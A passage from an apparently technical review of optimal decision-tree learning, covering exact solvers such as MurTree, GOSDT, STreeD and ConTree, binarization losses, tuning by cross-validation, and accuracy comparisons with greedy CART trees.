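The largest gains in speed have come from programs written specifically for trees. They rely on the fact that once the root test is fixed, the best subtree on the left does not depend on the choice of subtree on the right. Let E(S, d) be the fewest mistakes that a tree of depth at most d can make on a set of cases S. For d = 0 the tree is a single leaf, and E(S, 0) is the number of cases outside the majority class. For greater depths,

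E(S, d) = the minimum over all tests f of E(S_f, d − 1) + E(S_not-f, d − 1),

where S_f contains the cases that pass test f and S_not-f those that fail it. To include a price for each split, one adds it to the sum and also allows the tree to stop at a leaf.

The cardiac data had 2,352 candidate tests, which gives about 13 billion trees of depth 2. With the formula, a program tries each root test and finds the best test on each side separately. It scores at most 2,352 × 2 × 2,352 splits at the lower level, or about 11 million. The reduction is far larger at depth 3, where there are about 4 × 10²³ trees but the program scores only about 52 billion splits.

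Dynamic programming adds a cache to this procedure. The program stores the answer for each group of cases it has solved and looks it up when the group comes up again. Groups can recur because different sequences of tests can lead to the same cases. For example, testing the heart rhythm and then the response to drugs isolates the same patients as testing the response to drugs first. Some programs identify a group by the tests that led to it, regardless of order. This is quick, but it misses identical groups that result from different tests, as when two features always have the same value. Others, such as GOSDT (Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees), record exactly which cases are in the group, which takes more memory.

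Bounds save further work. Suppose the best tree so far makes 9 mistakes, and the program tries a new root test. If the best subtree for the left side makes 6 mistakes, the new tree is better only if the right subtree makes at most 2. If a lower bound shows that the right subtree must make at least 3, the program can drop this root test without solving the right side.

One such bound comes from cases with identical features but different labels, since every tree gets at least one of them wrong. Another comes from comparing similar groups. If the best subtree for one group makes 10 mistakes, the best subtree for any group that lacks only three of those cases makes at least 7, whatever else that group contains. The penalty on splits gives a third. If each split counts as five mistakes, a leaf with fewer than five cases is never worth creating.

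MurTree, a 2022 program by Demirović and colleagues, combines most of these ideas with a shortcut for the bottom two levels of the tree. For every pair of features, it counts how many cases in each class have both, then gets the other counts by subtraction. If 40 cases in a class have feature f and 15 of those also have g, then 25 have f without g. The program can then work out the error of every depth-two tree from these counts, without sorting the cases again for each tree.

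Van der Linden compared several exact programs on 23 datasets at depth 4, with no penalty on splits and a limit of ten minutes on a 16 GB machine. All features were yes-or-no. MurTree solved every dataset and GOSDT solved 18. Six of the results show the range:

| Dataset | Cases | Features | MurTree | GOSDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (Cleveland) | 296 | 56 | under 1 s | 28 s |
| German credit | 1,000 | 87 | under 1 s | 172 s |
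| Mushroom | 8,124 | 100 | under 1 s | over 10 min |
| Letter | 20,000 | 112 | 16 s | over 10 min |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 222 | 12 s | over 10 min |
| Splice | 3,190 | 255 | 51 s | over 10 min |

Every finished run proves that its tree is optimal for these features, and at depth 4 this can now take seconds. The comparison does not suit GOSDT, which relies on a penalty for each split to keep trees small. When van der Linden set this penalty at 1% of the cases, GOSDT solved 20 datasets, but it still took far longer on average than MurTree had without a penalty. GOSDT's developers had earlier found their program faster than DL8.5, a predecessor of MurTree, but in these tests DL8.5 was much faster. Van der Linden, whose own methods build on MurTree, attributes the reversal to the penalty used in the earlier comparison, which left GOSDT with much smaller trees to find, and to a version of the depth-two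 shortcut that has since been added to DL8.5.

The number of features matters more than the number of cases. Ionosphere has only 351 cases but took MurTree longer than Mushroom, which has 8,124. In the worst case, the work grows in proportion to

n · (2F)^D

for n cases, F features and depth D. Doubling the cases doubles the work, while doubling the features at depth 4 multiplies it by 16. Each extra level multiplies it by 2F. If running times grew at that rate, the 16 seconds for Letter would become about an hour at depth 5 and nine days at depth 6. Caching and bounds usually keep the growth below this, but they do not remove its exponential character.

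Subtrees can be solved separately only if the objective allows it. A rule that two groups of people must receive favorable predictions at similar rates applies to the whole tree, so the best left subtree may depend on the right one. STreeD, which van der Linden and colleagues published in 2023, is based on exact conditions for when subtrees can still be solved separately. It covers more tasks than researchers had expected, including unequal costs for different mistakes, the F1 score and some fairness rules. For these tasks, the program may have to keep several candidate subtrees for the same group of examples.

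### What is lost in turning numbers into yes-or-no features

Most of these programs accept only yes-or-no features, so the user must first convert ages, blood pressures and other numbers into that form, a step called binarization. Van der Linden gives the example of an age feature with 60 different values. There are 59 places to split it, but a user might keep only three tests: at most 18, at most 40 and at most 65. This makes the search much faster, but it can no longer find any tree that splits age at 52.

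The six cases from the previous section show how this can reduce accuracy. Suppose the user cuts both features once, at 0.5. Case 1 (class A) and case 3 (class B) are then both low on x₁ and x₂, so no tree can separate them. Cases 4 and 6 are high on both features and also have different labels. Every tree therefore makes at least two mistakes, however deep it is. A solver would return a tree with two mistakes and correctly certify it as optimal for the converted data. CART, working with the original numbers, classifies all six cases correctly.

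A certificate from such a program therefore applies only to trees built from the tests kept in binarization. A greedy tree that can use every threshold may have a lower training error than the certified tree, as in this example.

Keeping a yes-or-no feature for every possible threshold avoids the loss, but the number of features can reach thousands or even hundreds of thousands. MurTree's developers tested it on at most 1,163 features. Its table of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of features, so it soon runs out of memory. When Mazumder and colleagues tried this full conversion in 2022, GOSDT and the mixed-integer methods did not finish on any dataset within four hours, even at depth two, according to van der Linden's account.

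Quant-BnB works directly on numerical feature values. It first considers a few widely spaced thresholds for each feature, calculates bounds for the ranges between them, and looks more closely at the ranges it cannot rule out. Mazumder and colleagues, who developed the program, advise against using it for trees beyond depth three.

ConTree, which Briţa, van der Linden and Demirović published in 2025, uses the similarity between neighboring thresholds more fully. Suppose the best tree so far makes 12 mistakes, and the best tree that splits age at 50 makes 20. Moving the threshold past k patients moves them to the other side of the split. The side that gains patients cannot make fewer mistakes than before, and the side that loses them can make at most k fewer. The total is therefore at least 20 − k, so the threshold must pass at least nine patients before the tree can beat 12. ConTree can skip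 every threshold that passes fewer. Because the values are in order, it can also update its counts from one threshold to the next instead of recounting. Together, these techniques made it up to a hundred times faster than earlier methods for numerical features, and its certificates cover every threshold that CART could use.

### Recent methods and what they certify

Several papers from 2026 try to combine the speed of tree-specific programs with the general theory of optimization. One tool is column generation, which starts with a small selection of the possible pieces of a tree and adds others only when they could improve the solution. Earlier versions used single paths from the root to a leaf as the pieces. They solved only a relaxed version of the problem, in which a solution may consist of fractions of paths, so finishing did not prove that any real tree was optimal.

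Tu and Fan's formulation has no separate variables for each case and uses larger pieces that overlap. Each piece contains two neighboring leaves and all the tests above them, so a tree of depth 3 has four pieces. Neighboring pieces must have the same tests where they overlap. Tu and Fan proved that the relaxed problem then always has an optimal solution in whole numbers, which describes a real tree, so the solver no longer needs to branch. Their column-generation method certifies that a tree is optimal for yes-or-no features. In their experiments, this method and a related one reduced the average running time about tenfold compared with a leading exact program.

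*Recursive Pricing and Incumbent Subtree Column Generation for Solving Optimal Classification Trees* (Hu, Chen and Allen, 2026) presents a method that starts with a complete tree, which may come from CART, and looks for better subtrees to put into it. This resembles local search, except that each step can replace a whole subtree, and dynamic programming finds the best replacement. When the search covers the entire tree and finds no improvement, the tree is optimal among those the method considers. The user can stop the program at any time and still have a usable tree. On some of the paper's 27 datasets, the method certified optimality faster than mixed-integer solvers that also had a warm start.

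That certificate is also limited, because Hu and colleagues save time by leaving out some thresholds. They sort the cases by a feature's value and keep only the thresholds next to a change of class, then repeat this selection within the smaller groups that the retained splits create. This is safe for the splits just above the leaves, but they show that it can remove a threshold that the optimal tree needs higher up.

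*Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (Tu and Fan, 2026) handles data with many features by starting from a small set of candidate features and merging the cases that have become identical. With ten yes-or-no features and two classes, there can be at most 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 distinct records, however many cases the dataset contains. Each merged record is weighted by the number of cases it represents, so merging does not change the optimal tree for those ten features. On five datasets, merging made STreeD up to 121 times faster.

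The remaining problem is choosing the right features. Tu and Fan's adaptive version searches for the best tree using a small set of features, keeps the features that the best tree so far uses, replaces others and searches again. It was faster than the full search in matched comparisons at depths 2 to 4, and it still returned trees at greater depths, where programs using all the features ran short of time or memory. A certified solution is guaranteed to be optimal only for the features in that round, so the adaptive version is a heuristic for the full set of features. Its deeper trees have no certificate of optimality.

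## Limiting depth and choosing size by validation

Without a limit or penalty on size, an optimal tree would fit the training data as closely as the features allow, including chance patterns. Users therefore set a maximum depth and can then use validation data to choose a tree size within that limit.

### Why depth has a limit

One reason to limit depth is that training time can rise steeply with it. On synthetic data with 300 yes-or-no features and 100,000 cases, van der Linden and colleagues found that the exact program STreeD took seconds at depth 2, minutes at depth 3 and more than two hours at depth 4. With 100 features, it took seconds even at depth 4. ConTree, which keeps every threshold of a numerical feature, failed to finish within 24 hours on 17 of 109 real datasets at a depth limit of 4. Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, who developed ConTree, write that most leading methods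 do not scale beyond depth 3.

Overfitting would be a reason to limit depth even if computing time were unlimited. A full tree of depth 5 has 32 leaves. With 250 training cases, each leaf gets about eight on average, and a majority among eight cases can easily arise by chance. With 100,000 cases, the same tree averages more than 3,000 per leaf, and chance has much less effect on the majority.

The third reason to limit depth is readability. Following how a tree of depth D classified one case takes at most D questions, which is manageable even at depth 10. But checking the whole model means reading up to 2^D paths, which is 16 at depth 4 and 1,024 at depth 10, regardless of how much data is available.

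These considerations can lead to different depths. With 250 cases and 50 features, a solver can find an optimal tree of depth 4 in seconds, but the data may support only two or three splits. With a million cases, the data may support depth 10, but the solver cannot handle trees deeper than 4 and a doctor may want no more than depth 3. A published limit of depth 4 may therefore reflect the computing time available and be weak evidence of the depth the data support.

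Validation measures how well trees of different sizes predict new cases, so it can help only with overfitting. If the deepest trees tested predict best, even deeper ones might predict better, and only computing time or readability limits the depth. Some users skip validation and set the depth by hand, as Kapteyn and Willcox did for their digital twin, a computer model that tracks one physical object.

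Depth is also a crude measure of size. A tree of depth 3 can have three to seven splits, so many methods tune the number of splits as well, either directly or through the penalty α.

### The procedure in the 2017 paper

The penalty α can take infinitely many values, but a tree of depth at most D can have only 2^D different sizes, from no splits to 2^D − 1. Bertsimas and Dunn (2017), in *Optimal classification trees*, take advantage of this. Instead of trying a list of α values, which might skip some trees and find others repeatedly, they look for the best tree of each size and then work out which values of α would have selected it. The procedure goes as follows:

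1. For each depth D up to the maximum, and for each number C from 1 to 2^D − 1, find the tree with the fewest training mistakes among those with at most C splits.
2. Start each of these searches from the best tree found so far that satisfies the new limits.
3. Discard every tree that is not the best choice for any value of α.
4. Count the mistakes that the remaining trees make on a held-out set, and pick the tree with the fewest.
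5. Find the range of α for which that tree has the lowest objective, take the midpoint, and solve the problem again with this α on the training and held-out cases together.

For a maximum depth of 4, the first step involves 1 + 3 + 7 + 15 = 26 separate problems. Reusing earlier solutions as warm starts makes this more manageable. A tree with two splits is still allowed when the limit rises to three, as is a tree of depth 2 when the maximum depth rises to 3. Each search therefore starts with a tree at least as good as those found under tighter limits, so loosening a limit never makes the result worse, even if the solver runs out of time.

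Suppose the maximum depth is 2 and predicting one class for everyone makes 40 mistakes. The best trees with one, two and three splits make 20, 18 and 8. The objective from the second section is the number of mistakes divided by the baseline of 40, plus α for each split:

| Splits | Training mistakes | Objective | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1 | α above 0.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.5 + α | α from 0.15 to 0.5 |
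| 2 | 18 | 0.45 + 2α | no α |
| 3 | 8 | 0.2 + 3α | α from 0 to 0.15 |

The two-split tree beats the one-split tree only if α is below 0.05, and it beats the three-split tree only if α is above 0.25. No value satisfies both conditions, so the procedure discards the two-split tree. Going from one split to three removes 12 mistakes, or six per split, while the second split alone removes only two. The two-split tree would have to make fewer than 14 mistakes to be the best choice over some range of α.

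If the three-split tree makes the fewest mistakes on the held-out set, the tuned α is 0.075, the midpoint of 0 and 0.15.

Taking the midpoint helps keep the chosen tree size the same when the data change slightly. Suppose that, with the held-out cases added, the baseline makes 60 mistakes, the best one-split tree 30, the best two-split tree 27 and the best three-split tree 14. At α = 0.075, the three-split tree still has the lowest objective, about 0.46 against 0.58 for one split. At α = 0.14, which was also inside the original range, the one-split tree would have the lowest objective, 0.64 against 0.65 for three splits, so the refit would return a tree with one split instead of the three chosen by validation.

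The discarding step can remove the best tree before the held-out comparison. If the one-, two- and three-split trees would have made 11, 8 and 10 mistakes on the held-out set, the two-split tree would have been the best choice, but it had already been discarded. A penalty of α per split can never select such a tree, but a direct limit on the number of splits can.

Unfinished searches can also distort the result. As the previous section described, most trees in the 2017 benchmark had no proof of optimality. Suppose a two-split tree with 13 mistakes exists, but the solver stops at the one with 18. The 13-mistake tree would have been the best for α between 0.125 and 0.175, so the procedure would have kept it. Because the solver missed it, that tree never reaches the held-out comparison, and the ranges of α for the other trees come out too wide.

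Another weakness is that the 2017 paper used a single held-out set to choose α, not cross-validation. On 100 held-out cases, a tree with a true error rate of 10% makes 10 mistakes on average, but 7 or 13 would be ordinary. If one tree makes 8 mistakes and another makes 11, the difference may be due to chance.

### Tuning by cross-validation

Cross-validation reduces this dependence on luck by using every case for validation once. The software that Bertsimas and Dunn later developed supports it. *Package ‘iai’* (Dunn and Zhuo, 2024), the manual for using that software from the programming language R, describes a function that takes a grid (a list of settings to compare) and fits it with cross-validation. Other functions return the best combination of settings and the tree fitted with it. The manual's example uses the iris data with the depth fixed at 1, which illustrates the command but is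 too shallow for these data, because a tree with two leaves cannot predict all three species.

Suppose a program tunes the depth on 500 cases, in five parts of 100. The mistakes on each part, made by optimal trees fitted to the other 400 cases, might look like this:

| Depth | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 19 | 24 | 20 | 22 | 106 |
| 2 | 14 | 17 | 15 | 18 | 13 | 77 |
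| 3 | 12 | 16 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 73 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 19 | 18 | 14 | 81 |

Depth 3 has the lowest total, so the program fits a final tree of depth 3 to all 500 cases. With only one held-out set, the choice would have depended on which part was held out. Depth 4 does best on part 2, depth 2 does best on part 3, and depths 2 and 3 tie on part 5.

The lowest of the four totals corresponds to an error rate of 14.6%. The error rate on new data will probably be a little higher, because the lowest total will be low partly by chance.

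Depths 2 and 3 also differ by only four mistakes in 500. A user who cares about readability might reasonably choose depth 2, following the reasoning behind CART's one-standard-error rule. However, in preliminary tests with CART, van der Linden and colleagues found that taking the best-scoring value of α gave larger trees than the rule did, but better accuracy on new data.

Tuning α by cross-validation needs a small change to the 2017 procedure. Each fold produces its own trees and so its own ranges of α, whose midpoints will not match those from other folds. The simple solution is to fix a list of α values in advance and total the mistakes for each value across the folds.

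Cross-validation requires training many more trees. The example above needs 21, counting the final one. Google's *Overfitting and pruning*, a guide for developers who use ordinary decision trees, illustrates the method with ten groups, six maximum depths between 3 and 9, and four minimum numbers of cases between 5 and 20. That makes 24 combinations and 240 trees. Greedy trees are fast enough for this, but an exact search at depth 9 is usually too slow. Grids for optimal trees therefore stop at much smaller depths, and the largest depth in the biggest comparison so far was 5.

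### A comparison on 109 datasets

Researchers have tuned optimal trees in different ways. According to van der Linden and colleagues, Nijssen and Fromont tuned the minimum number of cases in a leaf, others tuned only the depth, the GOSDT developers tuned the penalty for each leaf, and the MurTree developers tuned both the depth and the number of nodes. Some researchers did no tuning. Nobody had compared these approaches, so van der Linden and colleagues included them in a large study of optimal and greedy trees.

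The researchers used 109 datasets from OpenML, a public collection, ranging from breast cancer records to electricity prices. Each has two classes, no missing values, at most 50 features and between 250 and 100,000 cases. The researchers cut each numerical feature at ten quantiles, thresholds that divide the cases into groups of roughly equal size, and converted categorical features into yes-or-no features. In the main experiments CART received the same converted features, so that any difference between the methods would come from the search.

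STreeD found the optimal trees by minimizing training mistakes directly. In this study, optimal trees trained this way were more accurate on new data than optimal trees trained to minimize Gini impurity.

The study tuned and tested trees on separate data. It split each dataset into five parts, used each part once as test data, and chose the tree size by five-fold cross-validation on the other four. Trying ten settings for a method therefore requires fitting 10 × 5 × 5 = 250 trees per dataset, plus the final fits.

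The researchers also tuned CART's α by cross-validation, choosing from at most 30 values for each training set. They capped the nominally unlimited version of CART at a depth of 20.

A difference of two percentage points in accuracy can be trivial on one dataset and large on another, so the study ranked the methods on each dataset and averaged the ranks instead of comparing average accuracy. If two methods tied for first, each received rank 1.5. The study then used a statistical test to determine how far apart two average ranks had to be before chance was unlikely to explain the difference.

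### How much the tuning method matters

For this question the maximum depth was 5, which allows up to 31 splits, and each approach could try at most ten settings:

| What is tuned | Values tried | Resulting trees |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum depth | 0 to 5 | Larger |
| Number of splits | Ten values from 0 to 31 | Smaller |
| Price of a leaf | From 0 to 5% of the cases | Smaller |
| Minimum cases in a leaf | From 1 to the size of the smaller class | Larger |
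| Smoothing | From 0 to 5% of the cases | Smaller |

Smoothing calculates a leaf's error as if the leaf held a few extra cases of each class. With two classes and one extra case of each, a leaf of four cases all of the same class has an estimated error of 1/6, or about 17%, while a leaf of 100 such cases has an estimated error of 1/102, or about 1%. Smoothing therefore penalizes small leaves even when they make no mistakes, and adding more cases increases the penalty.

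All five approaches were about equally accurate on new data, with no statistically significant difference between any two, and all were better than no tuning. The test could have missed a small difference, but with 109 datasets it would probably have detected a large one.

The approaches did differ in tree size and speed. Tuning the number of splits, the penalty per split or the smoothing gave the smallest trees. Limits on depth or leaf size left more unnecessary splits because they do not directly restrict the number of splits. Tuning the depth was by far the fastest, presumably because most of its searches are shallow, while the other approaches search repeatedly at the full depth. Van der Linden and colleagues recommend tuning the depth for large datasets, where tuning matters less.

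Trying more settings did not improve accuracy either. In a second experiment at depth 4, increasing the number of settings from five to ten and then to twenty usually made the trees smaller, but each doubling roughly doubled the running time.

The study did not test the 2017 procedure, but its results suggest that the procedure's careful treatment of α mainly produces smaller trees. A user interested only in accuracy could probably have tuned only the depth.

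The choice between tuning depth and tuning α matters more for CART. When CART's depth was otherwise unlimited, tuning depth instead of α made its trees significantly less accurate and also larger. A comparison that tunes both methods by depth can therefore seem fair but put CART at a disadvantage.

The range of values still has to be reasonable. In their experiments, GOSDT's developers set the penalty per leaf to one divided by the maximum number of leaves they wanted. The program minimizes the error rate plus the leaf penalties, so with a maximum of eight leaves, each leaf adds as much to the total as misclassifying an eighth of the cases. A perfect tree with eight leaves has a total of 8 × 1/8 = 1. With two classes, a single leaf misclassifies at most half the cases, so its total is at most 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625. The program therefore ranks the single leaf above the perfect eight-leaf tree.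 Van der Linden and colleagues consider this setting too conservative.

### Whether optimal trees overfit more

The most persistent objection to optimal trees is that an exhaustive search considers so many models that it is likely to find one that fits some small accidental pattern in the training data. Thomas Dietterich made this objection in 1995, drawing on experiments by Ross Quinlan and Mike Cameron-Jones. He concluded that a greedy method with a penalty on complexity was better.

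If he was right, the greedy method's weakness is also a safeguard, because it misses many misleading trees as well as many good ones. Guy Blanc and colleagues took a similar view in 2023, when they looked for a compromise between greedy and optimal search on the hypothesis that optimal methods tend to overfit. A year later Colin Sullivan and colleagues compared their own method, MAPTree, with two exact programs, DL8.5 and GOSDT. They reported that DL8.5 tended to overfit, while GOSDT tended to return trees too small to capture the pattern.

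Bertsimas and Dunn had already tried to answer the objection with experiments on synthetic data. OCT recovered the tree that had generated the data more closely than greedy methods did, which they describe as "refuting the notion that optimal methods overfit the training data". This evidence is weaker than they suggest because, according to van der Linden and colleagues, Bertsimas and Dunn set OCT's maximum depth to the depth of the true tree, which in itself prevents overfitting. A user with real data does not know the true depth, and the data may not have been generated by a tree at all.

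In the experiments behind the objection, the optimal trees were not properly tuned. Sullivan and colleagues averaged the results for each setting over all datasets instead of choosing a setting for each dataset. They also ran MAPTree without a depth limit but imposed one on its rivals. In another comparison from 2024, Sascha Marton and colleagues tuned every method except DL8.5, which they fixed at a maximum depth of four. An exact method with a fixed depth and no penalty will use every split that removes even one training mistake. Such comparisons therefore show only that optimal trees can overfit when they are not tuned.

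Van der Linden and colleagues trained optimal trees of depth three, with and without tuning, on samples of increasing size from three large datasets, the largest with 940,160 cases. Without tuning, the optimal trees overfit on small samples, and CART with the same depth limit was more accurate on new data, so Dietterich's worry was justified for untuned trees. With tuning, the problem disappeared and the optimal trees were consistently more accurate than depth-limited CART. Tuning made less difference as the samples grew.

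The researchers then added noise to synthetic data, where they could control how much of the pattern was accidental. In the standard setup, a random tree of depth three labeled 1,000 training cases with three numerical features. They added noise by randomly shifting the features or by flipping up to half the labels. The test sets had no noise, so a tree would gain nothing by fitting the errors. They repeated every setup 1,000 times.

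Optimal trees did not fall behind CART as noise increased, which suggests they are not especially sensitive to it. At every level of feature noise, the tuned optimal trees were smaller and more accurate than CART's, whether or not CART had a depth limit. They were also more accurate at every level of label noise. CART without a depth limit did worst when many labels were wrong, and its trees grew much larger, even though cross-validation had chosen its α.

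These data suit optimal trees, because a small tree had generated the labels. In a second, less favorable set of experiments, a straight boundary across several features separated the classes, and a tree with one feature per split can only approximate such a boundary with a series of steps. With little noise, unlimited CART was more accurate than the optimal trees, because it could use many more steps. As the noise increased, the optimal trees did better relative to CART, the opposite of what Dietterich's argument implies.

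## Whether optimal trees predict better than greedy ones

Bertsimas and Dunn claimed that OCT beats CART on real data by one to two percentage points on average. Some later researchers found the same advantage, while others found CART ahead, sometimes by a wide margin. Most of the disagreement arises because some researchers limit the greedy tree to the same depth as the optimal one and others let it grow deeper.

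### The 2017 benchmark

Bertsimas and Dunn used 53 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection kept by the University of California, Irvine. They divided each dataset at random into 50% training, 25% validation and 25% test data, and repeated this five times so that no result depended on a single lucky division. They trained OCT and OCT-H at maximum depths from 1 to 4, and trimmed CART's trees to the same depth. They also ran CART with a depth limit of ten. The main averages were:

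| Method | Maximum depth | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| CART | 2 | 76.2% |
| OCT | 2 | 78.0% |
| OCT-H | 2 | 81.0% |
| OCT | 4 | 80.4% |
| CART | 10 | 80.7% |

At depth 2, CART made 23.8 mistakes per 100 new cases, OCT made 22.0 (about 8% fewer), and OCT-H made about a fifth fewer than CART. OCT-H used at most three splits, though each could combine many features, and was slightly more accurate than the deeper trees in the last two rows.

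The last two rows already contain the later dispute. Once CART could grow past depth 4, OCT's advantage disappeared.

OCT's lead over depth-limited CART was largest at depth 2. Bertsimas and Dunn suspected that it shrank at depths 3 and 4 because the solver ran out of time before finding the best trees. Later evidence makes this plausible. Brita, van der Linden and Demirović ran the OCT formulation on 16 UCI datasets, with a warm start from CART and four hours for each (*Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound*, 2025). Even at depth 2, the solver did not prove any tree optimal, and on 11 datasets its lower bound was still zero when time ran out. Their own program, ConTree, solved each of these problems in at most 0.3 seconds.

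Olde (2022) tried to replicate the 2017 results on 17 UCI datasets at depths 1 to 3 and found that neither OCT nor OCT-H consistently beat CART. This is weak evidence against the original claim, because an average advantage of one or two percentage points is easy to miss with so few datasets.

### Deep greedy trees against shallow optimal ones

In *Non-Greedy Algorithms for Decision Tree Optimization* (2021), Zharmagambetov, Hada and colleagues compared eight tree-learning algorithms on 20 classification datasets. They concluded that OCT and GOSDT do well only on very small datasets and are often worse than CART on larger ones.

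They let CART grow to depth 30 in one implementation and without any limit in another, then pruned the trees by cross-validation. They could not find an OCT program online, so they copied its accuracy figures from the 2017 paper, where the maximum depth was 4. Figures for both methods are available for 13 datasets. The CART implementation with the limit of 30 was ahead on ten of these and OCT on three, and CART's average was 85.3% against 79.1% for OCT. Six of the datasets show what lies behind the averages:

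| Dataset | Classes | CART accuracy | CART depth | CART leaves | OCT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical recognition | 10 | 84.3% | 11.7 | 107 | 54.7% |
| Car evaluation | 4 | 96.4% | 11.8 | 57 | 78.8% |
| Landsat | 6 | 85.9% | 11.8 | 58 | 78.0% |
| Spambase | 2 | 91.9% | 10.7 | 42 | 86.1% |
| Breast cancer | 2 | 94.6% | 3.2 | 5.5 | 91.5% |
| Blood transfusion | 2 | 75.2% | 0 | 1 | 77.0% |

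The optical recognition data are handwritten digits. A tree of depth 4 has at most 16 leaves to cover the different ways people write ten digits, while CART used more than a hundred. This dataset and car evaluation together account for more than half of CART's total lead. On both, the comparison mainly shows that a large tree can beat a small one, and it provides little evidence about how greedy search compares with optimal search.

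But depth does not explain every result. On the breast cancer data, CART's trees had an average depth of 3.2, so most would have fit within OCT's limit, yet they were three points more accurate than OCT's. Perhaps the solver stopped too early or the tuning chose a poor α. The test cases also differed, since the copied figures came from different random splits of the data. On the blood transfusion data, pruning reduced CART's tree to a single leaf that predicted the same class for everyone, and OCT did better.

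Zharmagambetov and colleagues ran GOSDT themselves, but only with its default settings, because it was too slow to tune. By default, each leaf carried the same penalty as misclassifying 5% of the cases, so a split had to correct more than 5% of all the cases to be worth making. GOSDT finished on only five of the 20 datasets, and on two of those it returned a tree with a single leaf.

They also objected to the word "optimal", which they thought "misrepresents the reality" of a search that has to stop early. That criticism was fair for the 2017 method, but exact programs can now prove optimality at depth 4 on many datasets. Their other objection, that few real problems fit into such a small tree, holds up better because exact search is still slow beyond depth 4 or 5.

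Although they criticize OCT, their results for their own method, TAO (tree alternating optimization), support joint optimization. TAO starts with a finished CART tree and improves each test in turn while holding the others fixed, much like Dunn's local search. The resulting trees were about the same size as the original CART trees or smaller, and they were more accurate on all 20 datasets, by an average of 1.6 points.

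Van der Linden and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons and found that researchers who introduce an optimal method usually limit every method to the same depth, to show that theirs makes better small trees, while those who introduce other methods usually set no limit, because they want the highest accuracy. Nijssen and Fromont had made both kinds of comparison when they tested their early exact method against J48, a greedy program similar to CART. With the same converted data and the same minimum leaf size, the exact method was significantly better on 9 of 20 datasets and worse on one, although its trees were 1.5 times as large. When J48 could use the original numbers and make leaves of any size, it was more accurate on most of the datasets.

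### Accuracy at equal size

In the 109-dataset study described in the previous section, van der Linden and colleagues ran CART both with and without a depth limit. At equal depth, the optimal trees were ahead:

| Maximum depth for both methods | Average lead of optimal trees |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 points |
| 4 | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |

All three differences were statistically significant and match the size of the lead Bertsimas and Dunn had claimed. The lead also did not shrink with depth, which supports their suspicion that an unfinished search had lowered OCT's accuracy at depths 3 and 4.

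CART without a depth limit had the highest average accuracy, but it was only marginally ahead of the optimal trees of depth 5, and its trees were five times as large.

The researchers repeated the test with ConTree so that both methods could use every threshold of the numerical features. On the 92 datasets that ConTree finished, the optimal trees led by 1.2 points at depth 3 and 1.4 points at depth 4. These leads are close to the earlier ones, but this time they were not statistically significant.

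Brita and colleagues reported a much larger lead with the same program. On their 16 datasets, optimal trees of depth 3 were about 5 points more accurate than CART's, and 0.7 points more accurate than optimal trees built from coarsely converted features. The lead is probably larger because of the choice of datasets. Several of the 16 have between five and twelve classes, while all 109 datasets in the larger study have two. A tree of depth 3 has only eight leaves, so almost every split must be useful if the tree is to separate seven classes. For two-class problems, one to two points is the better-supported estimate.

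The advantage is also less certain under other measures. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. When van der Linden and colleagues trained and tested both methods on this measure, the optimal trees were significantly better at depth 3. At depth 4 their lead of 0.8 points was not significant. At depth 5 they led by 0.9 points on average, but CART had the better average rank because it won by a few points on more of the datasets and lost by a lot on a few.

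A depth limit is a somewhat arbitrary way to make two trees the same size, because a greedy tree might do better with the same number of leaves in a less balanced shape. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore also compared the methods across a range of sizes. Let e_i be the lowest test error a method achieves with at most i leaves. The area under the size-error curve is the average over all sizes up to s:

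(e_1 + e_2 + … + e_s)/s.

Suppose that, as the limit on leaves rises from one to four, an optimal method has errors of 30%, 20%, 12% and 12%, while a greedy method has errors of 30%, 24%, 18% and 12%. Both end at 12%, but the optimal method averages 18.5% and the greedy method 21%, because the optimal method has a lower error at two leaves and reaches 12% at three leaves instead of four.

With up to 16 leaves on the 109 datasets, optimal trees had significantly lower averages than CART under every objective tested except a Bayesian one. CART had no depth limit, while the optimal trees could not go deeper than 4, so the optimal trees' advantage doesn't depend on forcing CART into an unsuitable shape.

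An optimal tree can usually match the accuracy of a larger greedy tree, and it tends to beat a greedy tree of the same size by one or two percentage points. Someone who doesn't need to read the tree gains little from this, because CART can reach similar accuracy with far less computation by growing a larger tree.

### Which objective to optimize

Another advantage of exact search is that it can minimize mistakes directly, because it scores the finished tree. CART has to score each split with a substitute such as Gini impurity.

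An optimal tree can also be trained with a purity measure, and some researchers have argued that it should be. Van der Linden and colleagues tested this by training greedy and optimal trees of depth at most 4 with a range of objectives. Some were purity measures, such as Gini impurity and entropy, which improve when a split produces purer subsets, even if it corrects no mistakes. The others counted mistakes exactly or nearly so. CART, the greedy method, was significantly more accurate with the purity measures, while the optimal trees were significantly more accurate with the mistake counts. Which purity measure or which mistake count was used made no significant difference.

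A small example shows how purity can mislead an exact search. Take 100 cases, 50 from class A and 50 from class B, and two possible trees with two leaves each:

| Tree | Left leaf | Right leaf | Mistakes | Average Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 A, 10 B | 10 A, 40 B | 20 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 50 A, 22 B | 28 B | 22 | 0.306 |

Gini impurity favors tree 2 because its right leaf is pure. If the tree is still growing, that can be a sensible choice, since the right leaf needs no more splits and later splits can separate the classes in the left one. But if the tree is finished, tree 2 makes two more mistakes.

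Direct optimization matters even more when the goal is something other than accuracy. If one kind of mistake is worse than another, a greedy method needs a splitting rule that takes the difference into account. Researchers have proposed many such rules, and according to van der Linden and colleagues none is clearly better than the rest. An exact program doesn't need one, because it can directly minimize the total number of mistakes, weighted by how bad each one is.

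### Whether more data closes the gap

If greedy algorithms choose bad splits mainly because samples are small, more data would solve the problem. In a 2023 survey, Vinícius Costa and Carlos Pedreira suggested that the difference between greedy and optimal trees shrinks as data increase. They based this on 1995 experiments by Sreerama Murthy and Steven Salzberg, who compared greedy trees with the synthetic trees that had generated the labels, because they had no exact method that could handle enough data.

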